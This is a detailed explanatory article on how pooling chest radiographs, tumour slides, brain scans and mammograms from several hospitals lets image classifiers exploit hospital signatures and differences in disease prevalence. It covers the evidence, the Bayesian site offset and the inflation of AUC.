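# Confounding by site when medical images from several hospitals are pooled

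## Pooled imaging data, sites and disease prevalence

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest radiograph, and scores how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Developers train it on images labelled diseased or healthy. One hospital seldom has enough of these, so developers often merge images from several. Hospitals differ in how common the disease is among the people they image, and their images differ in ways unrelated to disease. Features that identify the hospital therefore help predict the label, and a classifier can gain accuracy on the merged data partly by using them. This is called confounding by site, and the accuracy gained this way may vanish at a hospital that supplied no training images.

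### What a site is, and why researchers pool

A site is the place an image comes from: a hospital system, or a department or scanner within one. In *Site effects how-to and when*, a review of brain-imaging methods, Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022) separate technical differences between sites (the make of scanner, the acquisition settings, the image processing) from differences in the sample (which people a study admitted, by what criteria, from what population). They add that "site" and "sample" are often indistinguishable, since each place has its own patients and machines. An image's site signature is the set of features, visible or not, that can be used to identify its site. Neural networks can detect this signature with very high accuracy.

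Pooling data means merging images from two or more sites into one training or test set. Bayer and colleagues list the usual motives: more observations give more statistical power, and a result that holds across independent groups of patients is more valuable than one from a single group. In chest radiography, anyone who wants variety also has to combine collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that most of the widely used public collections each come from a single institution or health system. ChestX-ray14 comes from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, Spain.

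Researchers still pool imaging datasets. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) uses MIMIC-CXR as its main dataset and adds three others to increase the number of training samples. *CXR-LLaVA*, which describes a language model for interpreting chest radiographs, uses 592,580 frontal images from public collections in Italy, Spain, Vietnam, the United States and elsewhere.

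### How far prevalence differs, and why

Prevalence here means the share of images in a dataset or site that carry the disease label. It is not the rate of disease in the surrounding population or among the hospital's patients, since a patient imaged daily for a week counts seven times.

Two studies supply much of the evidence on confounding by site, and their data show how much sites can differ. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the four public collections just named. The first three rows of the table come from the 2018 study and the rest from the 2023 study, so the NIH collection appears twice, with slightly different figures.

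| Collection | Images | Pneumonia | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 46.1% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR | about 243,000 | 6.82% | 23.18% |
| CheXpert | about 192,000 | 2.43% | 40.28% |
| NIH | about 113,000 | 1.31% | 11.94% |
| PadChest | about 100,000 | 4.84% | 5.99% |

Pneumonia is nearly thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH images. The gaps are smaller among the four public collections, where the prevalence of pneumonia ranges from 1.31% to 6.82% and that of effusion from 5.99% to 40.28%. The order of the sites also changes with the disease. Effusion is most common in CheXpert and least common in PadChest, but pneumonia is more common in PadChest than in CheXpert. The same site signature can therefore count towards one diagnosis and against another.

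Pneumonia prevalence differs between the sites partly because they image different patients. Most of the Mount Sinai radiographs were portable inpatient scans, which doctors order for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas every Indiana radiograph came from an outpatient. The NIH does not report its mix of inpatients and outpatients. Zech and colleagues think it includes many outpatients, but they infer this from its low pneumonia rate, so this is hardly independent evidence of why the rate is low. Prevalence also varies within a hospital. Among portable scans at Mount Sinai, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department.

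The public collections also differ in how their curators chose patients. MIMIC-CXR contains all the chest radiographs taken between 2011 and 2016 of patients who had one in the emergency department during those years (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*). Rafferty and Rajan describe the collection as intensive-care data, which does not fit this procedure. CheXpert mixes inpatients and outpatients (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019, *CheXpert*). PadChest contains the chest radiographs that one hospital's radiologists reported over nine years (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019, *PadChest*). Season and geography can also shift prevalence (*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, 2023).

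The rest of the explanation is how reports are turned into labels. Rereading hundreds of thousands of radiographs would take too long, so researchers mostly use software to extract labels from the radiologists' original reports. When a radiologist hedges, researchers must decide how to label the image. For the Mount Sinai images, Zech and colleagues marked an image positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a broader rule than the one used for the NIH or Indiana labels.

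Pneumonia prevalence in the CheXpert training set varies more than fourfold depending on how researchers count the uncertain cases, which Irvin and colleagues labelled separately. Of the studies in that set, 2.44% are positive for pneumonia and a further 8.34% are uncertain. Prevalence is 2.44% if the uncertain studies are counted as negative, about 2.7% if they are dropped, and 10.8% if they are counted as positive.

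Labels can disagree in substance as well as in strictness. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) compared the original NIH labels with other groups' labels for the same images. The F1 score, which measures agreement on positive cases and is 100% when they match perfectly, was as low as 10% for pneumonia. Pneumonia may be an especially bad case because, as Bustos and colleagues stress, its diagnosis depends heavily on laboratory tests, symptoms and clinical judgement, none of which appear in the image.

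*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change in the balance of diseased and healthy cases a prevalence shift, and a change in how annotators define the classes an annotation shift. Both look the same in the pooled training data, as a higher share of positives at one site. Knowing the hospital gives a doctor real information about a patient if the hospital images sicker people, but it only predicts the label if the hospital's labelling software marks scans positive more readily. Both causes probably operate at Mount Sinai, and Zech and colleagues do not try to say how much each contributes.

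### Training by average loss, and the usual tests

Most classifiers learn by minimising an average loss. For image *i*, let *y*ᵢ be the label (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy) and *p*ᵢ the probability of disease that the model gives. The common choice of loss, cross-entropy, averaged over *n* images, is

L = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ [ *y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ) ].

With natural logarithms, a diseased image that receives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that receives 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, to lower the average. The formula does not distinguish between a shadow in the lung and a marker that a technician placed in the corner of the frame, so the model can use any feature that lowers the average over the pooled images.

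Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe how ordinary training tends to fit a model's predictions for each recognisable group of images to the disease prevalence of that group in the training data. They compared chest radiographs with and without a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung, and did not study hospitals. Their reasoning seems to apply to any group that a model can recognise from the image, including sites.

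Researchers usually judge the trained model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. A model with no predictive ability has an AUC of 0.5 (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024), and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a pooled test set, the two images may come from different hospitals, so a difference in prevalence between hospitals can inflate the AUC.

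The source of the test images also matters. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a reporting guideline for studies that extract quantitative features from medical images, defines a test as internal if its data come from the same institutions as the training data, and external if they come from different ones. Holding back a fifth of the patients before training guards against a model that has memorised individual images, but not against one that has learned to recognise hospitals, because the held-back images have the same site signatures and much the same disease prevalences as the training images. An external test, on images from a site that contributed no training data, can expose this problem.

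### Confounding, encoding and reliance

In most of medicine, confounding is a concern because it distorts estimated effects. Suppose researchers want to measure how much a psychiatric disorder thins the cortex, but scanned most of their patients on one scanner and most of the healthy volunteers on another. The difference they measure then combines the effects of the disorder and the scanner. Bayer and colleagues write mainly about this problem, and they warn that overcorrecting for site can remove part of the effect of interest along with the unwanted site differences.

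A classifier need not estimate an effect, so site distorts its prediction instead, the score it gives an image. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* uses "confounding bias" in this sense, for spurious associations between a model's inputs and its target that can harm the model's biomedical validity and ability to generalise. Unlike a confounder that biases an effect estimate, a confounder in a predictive model can make the predictions more accurate, as long as the test data have the same mix of hospitals and prevalences as the training data. A high internal AUC is therefore not evidence that confounding is absent.

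Showing that a model can identify the hospital an image came from does not show that it uses the hospital to make its predictions. Similarly, a teacher marking unsigned essays may recognise every pupil's handwriting without it affecting her marks. One could test whether it does by having an essay copied word for word in another hand and seeing whether the mark changes.

A model encodes site if the site can be read out of its internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts an image before scoring it, whether or not its predictions use that information. It relies on site if its disease score would change when the site signature changed and the disease did not. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, draw the same distinction for patient characteristics such as race, and remark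 that it is unclear how to establish whether a model uses what it encodes. Compton and colleagues found some correlation between hospital and disease in every pair of hospitals they combined, but note that this does not guarantee that a model trained on the pair will learn it.

To reduce a model's reliance on site, researchers can resample the data so that every site has the same disease prevalence, penalise the model if its representation reveals the site, or correct its features or scores site by site. Each remedy changes something that is easy to measure, so it may hide the model's reliance on site from that measurement without removing it.

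### How the two main studies work

Zech and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, the standard type of model for images at the time, on three sets: NIH images alone, Mount Sinai images alone, and the two together. The networks were trained to predict nine diagnoses at once, though only pneumonia was of interest. For the NIH and Mount Sinai data, the researchers assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing, so that no patient appeared in more than one group. They kept all the Indiana images out of the pneumonia training and used them as an external test. The Indiana set has only 39 images with pneumonia, so an AUC measured on it has wide error margins.

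They also ran a controlled version, drawing five groups of 20,000 patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai data, half from each site, with overall pneumonia prevalence held at 5%. Only the prevalence at each site varied. It was 9.9% at one and 0.1% at the other, 9% and 1%, or 5% at both, and they ran each unequal split in both directions. Because the natural datasets also differ in patients' ages, labelling rules and much else, this experiment isolates the effect of prevalence better than comparing the raw collections can.

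Compton and colleagues tested whether adding a second hospital's data helps. They used each of the four collections as the base and added each of the others in turn, for nine labels: seven specific findings, "any" of those findings, and "no finding". This gave 108 comparisons between a model trained on one hospital and a model trained on two, with three training runs for each configuration. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images divided by hospital and label, such as the diseased images from hospital A. A model that calls nearly every image from a low-prevalence hospital healthy can have a high average accuracy while missing most of the disease there, but its worst-group accuracy will be low.

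The two designs test for different failures. The Indiana test shows whether performance carries over to a hospital that was not in the training data. In the 2023 study, the test data always include both hospitals, so the test is entirely internal once the second hospital's images are added to the training set. It can then reveal whether the model performs poorly for some patients at the hospitals it was trained on.

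## How an image reveals the hospital it came from

A classifier can exploit a difference in disease prevalence between two hospitals only if it can tell their images apart, which it nearly always can. Networks trained to identify the source of chest radiographs, tumour slides, brain scans and mammograms do far better than chance, even after researchers have removed the obvious clues.

### What makes up a site signature

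The most visible clue to which hospital a chest radiograph came from is often a small metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a corner of the frame, to mark left or right. The token's appearance varies from hospital to hospital. Scanners may also add text to the image. Rafferty and Rajan also point to medical devices, such as the breathing tubes and chest drains common in MIMIC-CXR and the pacemakers in CheXpert. Unlike a token, a device also gives information about how ill the patient is.

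Other clues are hard or impossible to see. Detectors, exposure settings and image compression vary between hospitals. Curators also shrank the images and adjusted their contrast in different ways before releasing the public collections, and Rafferty and Rajan note that most collections do not document these steps. Framing varies too. Dack and Dai (2025) found in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* that the left lung fills 16.8% of the average PadChest image but 12.2% of the average CheXpert image.

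Curators process images before release, so a network that identifies which public collection an image came from may be detecting that processing rather than the hospital. The distinction doesn't matter for a classifier trained on the pooled collections, which can use either clue. But accuracy on public collections may overstate how well a network could identify the same hospitals from images in their own archives.

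A tumour slide goes through more steps than a radiograph. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes how each step adds to the signature. The laboratory either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, and both methods leave characteristic artefacts. Technicians then stain it with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin, whose colour and intensity depend on their formulation and on how long they are applied. Scanner calibration, magnification and compression add further differences. Hospitals also treat different patients, so part of the signature is biological.

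### Reading the site from a chest radiograph

Zech and colleagues trained a network to sort radiographs by hospital system. On images held back from training, it correctly identified 99.95% of those from the NIH (all but 12 of 22,062) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai (all but 2 of 8,388). It was less accurate on Indiana images (95.59%), but Indiana had supplied far fewer images for training.

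The researchers used the network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a grid of 7 × 7 regions, to find out which parts of the image mattered. For each region, they calculated how confidently the network would identify the NIH as the source from that region's values alone. In a sample of 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough for at least 95% confidence. The lowest count was 21, and in some images all 49 were enough. The corners, where the metal tokens usually lie, contributed most, but the network did not need them. Each value in this layer depends on pixels well outside its own region, so the result does not quite prove that each patch of the radiograph is sufficient by itself.

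In the same study, a network also sorted portable radiographs from one hospital, Mount Sinai, by department. It made no errors on 5,805 test images from inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. The researchers worked out why only afterwards, when they went through the images by hand and saw obvious differences they had missed. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive held the Fujifilm images in an inverted colour scheme, with air white instead of black, and these images also carried distinctive text.

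Compton and colleagues tested small patches more directly, by cropping the images before training. They took equal numbers of radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH and PadChest, and trained networks to identify the source from a square at the centre of each image, which excluded any corner token. Accuracy was 99.9% with the whole image (224 × 224 pixels), 97.4% with a 64-pixel square and 90.4% with a 32-pixel square. With 8 × 8 pixels, less than a seven-hundredth of the image's area, accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

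In an easier version of the task, the network only had to separate MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images, and it was 99.6% accurate on the 8 × 8 squares. Part of this accuracy may come from file formats. Dack and Dai had to convert the NIH and PadChest images from PNG, a lossless format, to JPEG to match the other two collections. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves slight traces, so the network may have been detecting compression as much as anything that happened in a hospital.

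Dack and Dai tried to remove such differences. They drew 100,000 frontal radiographs from each of the same four collections, saved them all as JPEGs with the same compression setting, resized them and standardised each image's pixel values. They then cropped each image to the lungs and blacked out the two top corners. Some traces of earlier compression may have survived, because saving a file again does not undo it. The table gives the average F1 score of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on these images and on more heavily altered versions. Guessing would score about 25%.

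| Image given to the network | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Lung crop with top corners blacked out | 99.28% |
| The same, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.67% |
| The same, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.81% |
| The same, with every pixel shuffled | 62.52% |
| Lungs, heart and aorta only | 98.96% |
| Filled organ shapes, without the original pixels | 86.59% |
| Organ contours only | 88.62% |

Shuffling the patches rearranges the anatomy but preserves the fine texture within each patch, and it lowers the network's accuracy very little. Shuffling every pixel also destroys the texture and leaves only the mix of light and dark values, but the network still performs well above chance. From this, Dack and Dai conclude that intensity and texture are the main sources of the signature and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The claim about anatomy seems too strong, since the network still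 scored 88.62% on contours, which contain no texture or brightness. The contours may not be purely anatomical, because they come from a segmentation program whose errors may differ between collections. Still, the results are consistent with a signature that has several parts, more than one of which is nearly enough to identify the source on its own.

Rafferty and Rajan removed a different clue, how often each hospital takes each view, by keeping only posteroanterior views, for which the X-ray beam passes through the patient from back to front. Their classifier still identified the source of the images with almost perfect accuracy.

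### Tumour slides, brain scans and mammograms

Howard and colleagues studied The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour samples from many hospitals. For each of six cancers, they trained a network to identify which hospital a slide came from, and measured its AUC for separating each hospital's slides from the rest. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer.

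Differences between patients explain little of this signature. A network trained on clinical characteristics instead of images identified the hospital with an average AUC of only 0.623. The AUC was highest for colorectal cancer, at 0.781, and close to chance for squamous cell lung cancer, at 0.511. Clinical records may not capture some biological differences, but most of the signature probably comes from how laboratories prepare and scan the slides.

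If so, correcting the colours should help. Howard and colleagues tried several of the standard methods pathology researchers use for this, including converting the slides to greyscale. All of them made the hospital harder to identify, greyscale most of all, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method.

The researchers also built an artificial signature, using breast cancer slides from a single contributor, the University of Pittsburgh, so that real differences between hospitals would play little part. The network had to pick out 23 target slides from a group of 69. When all 23 targets were given an artificial staining effect, the network identified them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. Stain normalisation is meant to remove such effects, but even the most successful method, greyscale, reduced the AUC only to 0.934. The drop is similar to the one for real hospitals,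 which supports the view that staining is a large part of the real signature and that normalisation removes it incompletely.

Brain scans give a similar result. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) collected 1,880 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from 41 sites, roughly half of them from patients with Parkinson's disease. They removed the skull from each scan, aligned the brains to a common template, and trained a network to identify the site, which it did correctly 85% of the time. Accuracy was still 85% after they applied histogram matching, a common form of intensity harmonisation that adjusts each scan's grey values so that their distribution matches that of a reference image.

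They then replaced each scan with a deformation map, which contains no grey values and records only how much each part of the brain must expand or shrink to fit the template. Accuracy fell to 54%, still far above chance with 41 sites. As a check, they shuffled all the scans into ten artificial sites of equal size. Networks trained to tell these apart were about 10% accurate, no better than guessing, so the earlier results must reflect real differences between the sites.

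Patient mix seems to matter more here than in the tumour slides. Disease status and scanner type both contributed significantly to site recognition for all three kinds of image, and age contributed when the network used only deformation maps. The network also tended to confuse sites from the same study. Sites in one such study, the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, could mostly use their own scanning protocols, but the study was designed around newly diagnosed patients, so similar patients may explain some of the confusion.

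In the most recent of these experiments, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared screening mammograms from Newfoundland and Labrador with two public collections, one of them Chinese. They removed labels, markers and background, cropped every image to the breast, flipped the right breasts so that all faced the same way, and rescaled each image's intensities to the same range. They then took a network that other researchers had trained on mammograms and, without changing it, trained a single linear layer on top to identify each image's collection. The classifier separated the three collections almost perfectly.

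This comparison is easier than the others, partly because one of the public collections is digitised film, while the other two come from digital machines. Disease also differs sharply between the sources, since only 1.29% of the Newfoundland exams had suspicious findings and the public collections contain no normal screening exams. But disease alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the same unchanged network, with a linear layer trained for diagnosis, reached an AUC of only 0.737 at picking out the suspicious exams within the Newfoundland collection.

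### Why removing one clue does not remove the signature

Although the metal tokens are a strong clue, blacking them out does not stop a classifier from identifying the hospital, because the remaining clues are enough. Suppose an image has ten independent features, each four times as likely at hospital A as at hospital B, and the two hospitals supply equally many images. The odds that the image came from A are then 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Deleting one feature lowers them to about 260,000 to one, so the classifier would still choose A. Real features overlap, so the odds grow more slowly than this, but the experiments show the same pattern. When Dack and Dai enlarged the black patches over the corners, the F1 score fell only from 99.28% to 99.15% with the largest patches.

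Similarly, normalisation fails because each method equalises only the properties it was designed to equalise. Histogram matching gives every scan the same overall distribution of grey values but does not adjust for where those values lie. If a scanner's receiving coil makes one side of the head slightly brighter, or its magnetic field stretches part of the image, the effect can remain. Stain normalisation makes colours more similar but does little to reduce differences in texture. Howard and colleagues compared slides from 14 hospitals on simple colour statistics, such as the average amount of red, and on measures of texture, which describe how neighbouring pixels relate to one another. After normalisation, every texture measure still varied more between hospitals than any colour statistic.

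Another approach is to vary the images at random during training, so that a network cannot depend on a particular brightness or sharpness. Dack and Dai tried 13 such alterations, and their network still reached an F1 score of 98.30% on the lung crops.

Normalising texture too could make the hospital harder to identify, but it risks removing information that pathologists and networks use to recognise tumours. Howard and colleagues warn that texture measures are closely tied to tumour biology and probably have to be preserved. Greyscale conversion hides the hospital most effectively, but it probably discards useful biological information as well. The problem is worse when hospitals see different kinds of patients, because some differences between their images are then anatomical, such as the different shape of an older patient's brain. Statistical harmonisation, which adjusts extracted features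 instead of pixels, involves the same trade-off between removing hospital differences and keeping biological ones.

### Why a readable signature does not prove reliance

Almost all the networks described so far were trained only to identify the source of an image. A disease classifier may not use the same information, and Souza and colleagues say they did not show that it would.

Compton and colleagues examined networks they had trained only to detect disease. They took each network's internal representation of an image just before the final layer, and trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates groups of points with a flat boundary, to identify the hospital from it. They did this separately for diseased and healthy images so that differences in prevalence could not help. The classifier identified the hospital with near-perfect accuracy whichever disease and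 whichever one or two hospitals the network had been trained on, even when it had to identify hospitals that had supplied none of the network's training images. The same representations gave only 70–80% accuracy for disease, which the networks had been trained to detect. Zech and colleagues similarly found that hospital accounted for more of the variation between images than pneumonia did.

These disease networks therefore encode site, but they may not rely on it. The last step in such a network is simple enough to show why. If **z** is the representation, the network computes a disease score

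s = **w** · **z** + b,

where **w** is a list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose that taking the same picture at another hospital would shift the representation by **d**. A support vector machine can detect the shift if it is large compared with the ordinary variation between images. The disease score, however, changes by **w** · **d**, which is zero if the weights give no net importance to that direction. A network can therefore encode site almost perfectly and give every patient the same score as it would have given at the other hospital. It can also turn a faint trace of site into a large change in score, if the weights in that direction are large.

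The networks trained at a single hospital still produced representations that separated all four hospitals, even though the hospital was the same for every training image and so could not have helped them predict disease. (Scanners may have varied within the hospital, so scanner differences may have been of some use for prediction.) Compton and colleagues also cite earlier work in which images grouped by scanner type even in the representations of an untrained network with random weights. Networks of this kind seem to encode site almost by default, so finding site in their representations is only weak evidence that they rely on it to predict disease.

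In tumour slides, how much a network relies on hospital signatures seems to depend on what it has to predict. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict many characteristics of the same cancers from slides with the same hospital signatures, then measured how much accuracy fell when no hospital supplied both training and test slides. For characteristics with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade, the loss was mostly small or absent. For the ancestry of breast cancer patients, which varies greatly between hospitals, accuracy fell to about chance.

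## How a prevalence difference makes site predictive of disease

The pooled data determine whether a network can lower its training loss by using the site, and we can calculate from Bayes' theorem how much the site should change the prediction.

### The site offset

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Let *x* be an image, *s* the site it came from and πₛ the prevalence at that site. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of disease:

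P(diseased | *x*, *s*) / P(healthy | *x*, *s*) = [*p*(*x* | diseased, *s*) / *p*(*x* | healthy, *s*)] × [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)].

The fraction in the first bracket is the likelihood ratio. It measures the evidence in the image by comparing how often diseased and healthy patients at the site produce an image like this one. The other bracket is the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image.

A pooled classifier receives only *x*, without a note of the hospital. But if the site can be read from the image with certainty, knowing *x* includes knowing *s*, and the left-hand side is simply the odds of disease given the image. In logarithms,

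log-odds(diseased | *x*) = log [*p*(*x* | diseased, *s*) / *p*(*x* | healthy, *s*)] + logit(πₛ),

where logit(π) means log[π/(1 − π)]. Over a large sample, average cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones in the pooled data, so training pushes the model towards this formula. The term logit(πₛ) is the site offset, a constant that the classifier adds to the log-odds of every image from a given site.

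For pneumonia, the offset is −0.65 at Mount Sinai, where prevalence is 34.2%, and −4.41 at the NIH, where it is 1.2%. This difference of about 3.75 means the odds of pneumonia are roughly 43 times as high at Mount Sinai. If an image shows a shadow that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, the best pooled prediction is 72% when the image is recognizably from Mount Sinai and 6% when it is recognizably from the NIH. An NIH image would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 43 to get the same prediction as a Mount Sinai image with no evidence either way.

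Kina and Petersen reach the same conclusion from calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the images it gives a 30% probability of disease are diseased. If a model is calibrated within each site, as ordinary training tends to ensure, its average score at each site equals the prevalence there, so two sites with different prevalences must receive different average scores.

The offset is correct for the pooled data, in which a Mount Sinai image is more likely to carry the pneumonia label. The formula gives the same offset whatever the reason the prevalences differ. If Mount Sinai's rate is high partly because its labelling rule was broader, the offset includes the effect of that rule.

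### When the offset changes predictions

Site strongly affects a model's predictions only if the model can detect the site's signature in the image, disease prevalence differs between hospitals, and the visible evidence of disease leaves some doubt.

The signature can help predict disease even if it doesn't identify the hospital with certainty. Suppose the visible clues make it 90% likely that an image came from Mount Sinai and 10% likely that it came from the NIH, and provide no other information about disease. The expected prevalence for such an image is 30.9%. For an image with these chances reversed, it is 4.5%. The odds of disease differ between the two images by a factor of about 9.5, compared with 43 when the hospital is known, so the effect is still large when the hospital is only partly hidden from a model.

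If a disease is equally prevalent at every hospital, knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help predict who is ill. When prevalences differ, how well site predicts disease depends more on the ratio of the odds than on the gap in percentage points. Prevalences of 1% and 5% give a fivefold difference in odds, while 41% and 45% give a factor of only 1.2. The effect of site also varies by diagnosis. Given the prevalences that Compton and colleagues report, recognizing that an image came from CheXpert rather than PadChest should multiply the odds of effusion by about 11 and halve the odds of pneumonia.

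Knowing the hospital helps a model mainly when the image leaves doubt about the disease, because strong evidence outweighs the difference in prevalence. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the probability of disease is 99.98% at Mount Sinai and 99.2% at the NIH, so knowing the hospital adds almost nothing. Pneumonia is rarely that clear on a chest radiograph. The strength of the image evidence may also explain why the tumour-slide networks of Howard and colleagues lost little accuracy at new hospitals when predicting tumour grade but much more when predicting ancestry.

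A model that has learned nothing about lungs can still reduce its loss by identifying the hospital. If it assigns every Mount Sinai and NIH image a pneumonia probability of 10.3%, the pooled prevalence, its average cross-entropy is 0.331. If it uses the prevalence at each image's own hospital instead, the average falls by about a third, to 0.224. Knowing the site helps less as the model learns to recognise pneumonia, but it stops helping only when the model can diagnose every image with certainty.

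The derivation describes the best possible prediction, and a real network may use the site less or more than that prediction would. It also assumes the network can learn the likelihood ratio separately for each site, although the two hospitals' healthy patients may look quite different. The formula therefore shows why using the site can improve predictions, but evidence that networks do use it has to come from their scores.

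### The AUC of a rule that ignores the anatomy

Suppose a rule uses no information about the lungs and gives every image from the high-prevalence site one score and every image from the low-prevalence site a lower one. Let *a* be the share of diseased images that come from the high-prevalence site, and *b* the share of healthy images that do.

To find the rule's AUC, draw one diseased and one healthy image at random. With probability *a*(1 − *b*), the diseased image comes from the high-prevalence site and the healthy one from the low-prevalence site, and the rule orders them correctly. With probability (1 − *a*)*b*, it is the other way round and the rule gets them wrong. Otherwise both come from the same site and tie, which counts as half a success. Adding the successes gives

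AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = ½(1 + *a* − *b*).

Zech and colleagues list 14,515 pneumonia images at Mount Sinai and 1,353 at the NIH, so *a* is 0.915. Of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, 27,881 come from Mount Sinai, so *b* is 0.201. The formula gives an AUC of about 0.857. The researchers measured 0.861 when they scored their test images by hospital prevalence alone. The small difference is unsurprising because the test set holds only a fifth of the patients and has a slightly different mix of cases.

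An AUC of 0.861 would look respectable in a paper about detecting pneumonia. It is higher than any network in the study achieved on images from a single hospital.

Mount Sinai and the NIH are an extreme pair, however. Applied to the prevalences and approximate dataset sizes that Compton and colleagues give, the same formula yields a site-only AUC of about 0.69 for effusion in CheXpert and PadChest combined, and 0.62 for pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert combined. The AUC also depends on how many images come from each site. If Mount Sinai and the NIH had supplied the same number of images, with their prevalences unchanged, the site-only rule would have had an AUC of 0.78.

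*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) gives the usual description of AUC as independent of prevalence, which is correct for overall prevalence. Copying every diseased image in a test set ten times leaves the AUC unchanged, because the scores of diseased and healthy images keep the same distributions. But a difference in prevalence between sites can affect the AUC of the pooled images. Diseased images then come disproportionately from one site and healthy images from another, so any difference in score between the sites looks like a difference between diseased and healthy images.

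### Splitting the pooled AUC into pairs

Kallus and Zhou show that a pooled AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for each combination of groups. They studied fairness between groups of people, in data such as predictions of reoffending, but their algebra works for any grouping, including images grouped by site. In each combination, one site supplies the diseased images and the same or another site supplies the healthy ones. Each combination is weighted by its share of all diseased–healthy pairs. Within-site AUC uses only the pairs whose two images share a site.

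The shares for the Mount Sinai and NIH data follow from the image counts.

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% |

About three quarters of the pairs are therefore cross-site, and in nearly all of these the diseased image comes from Mount Sinai. A site offset helps rank these pairs correctly and hurts only in the 1.7% of pairs where the diseased image is from NIH and the healthy one is from Mount Sinai. It doesn't affect same-site pairs, because it adds the same constant to both scores.

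The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Weighted by the pair shares in the table, the two within-site results contribute 0.198 to the pooled AUC. The other 0.733 of the pooled AUC must come from the cross-site pairs, which are 74.8% of all pairs, so the network must have ordered about 98% of them correctly.

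The next table repeats the calculation for the networks trained on one hospital's images. The last column is calculated from the published AUCs and the whole-dataset image counts; Zech and colleagues do not report it. Using the test set's own counts would change the values slightly.

| Trained on | AUC within Mount Sinai | AUC within NIH | Pooled AUC | Cross-site pairs ordered correctly (calculated) |
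|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 98% |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 89% |
| NIH only | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 79% |
| Site-only rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 98% |

Pooling hardly changed how well the networks ranked patients within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, the joint network scored 0.805, compared with 0.802 for the network trained there alone. At the NIH, it scored 0.733, compared with 0.750. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Pooling did improve the ranking of images from different hospitals, and on those pairs the joint network did about as well as the rule that ignores the anatomy.

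The Mount Sinai network was trained without NIH images, so it cannot have learned the difference in prevalence between the two hospitals, yet it ordered 89% of the cross-site pairs correctly. Most of these pairs compared a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia, often an inpatient too ill to leave the ward, with an NIH patient without it, who was probably less ill overall. That may be an easier comparison than one between two Mount Sinai inpatients. The network may also have learned to associate portable scans with pneumonia from differences between departments at Mount Sinai. A pooled AUC above the within-site AUCs therefore does not alone prove that a network has learned a site offset. The rise to 98% after pooling, with almost no change within either hospital, is stronger evidence.

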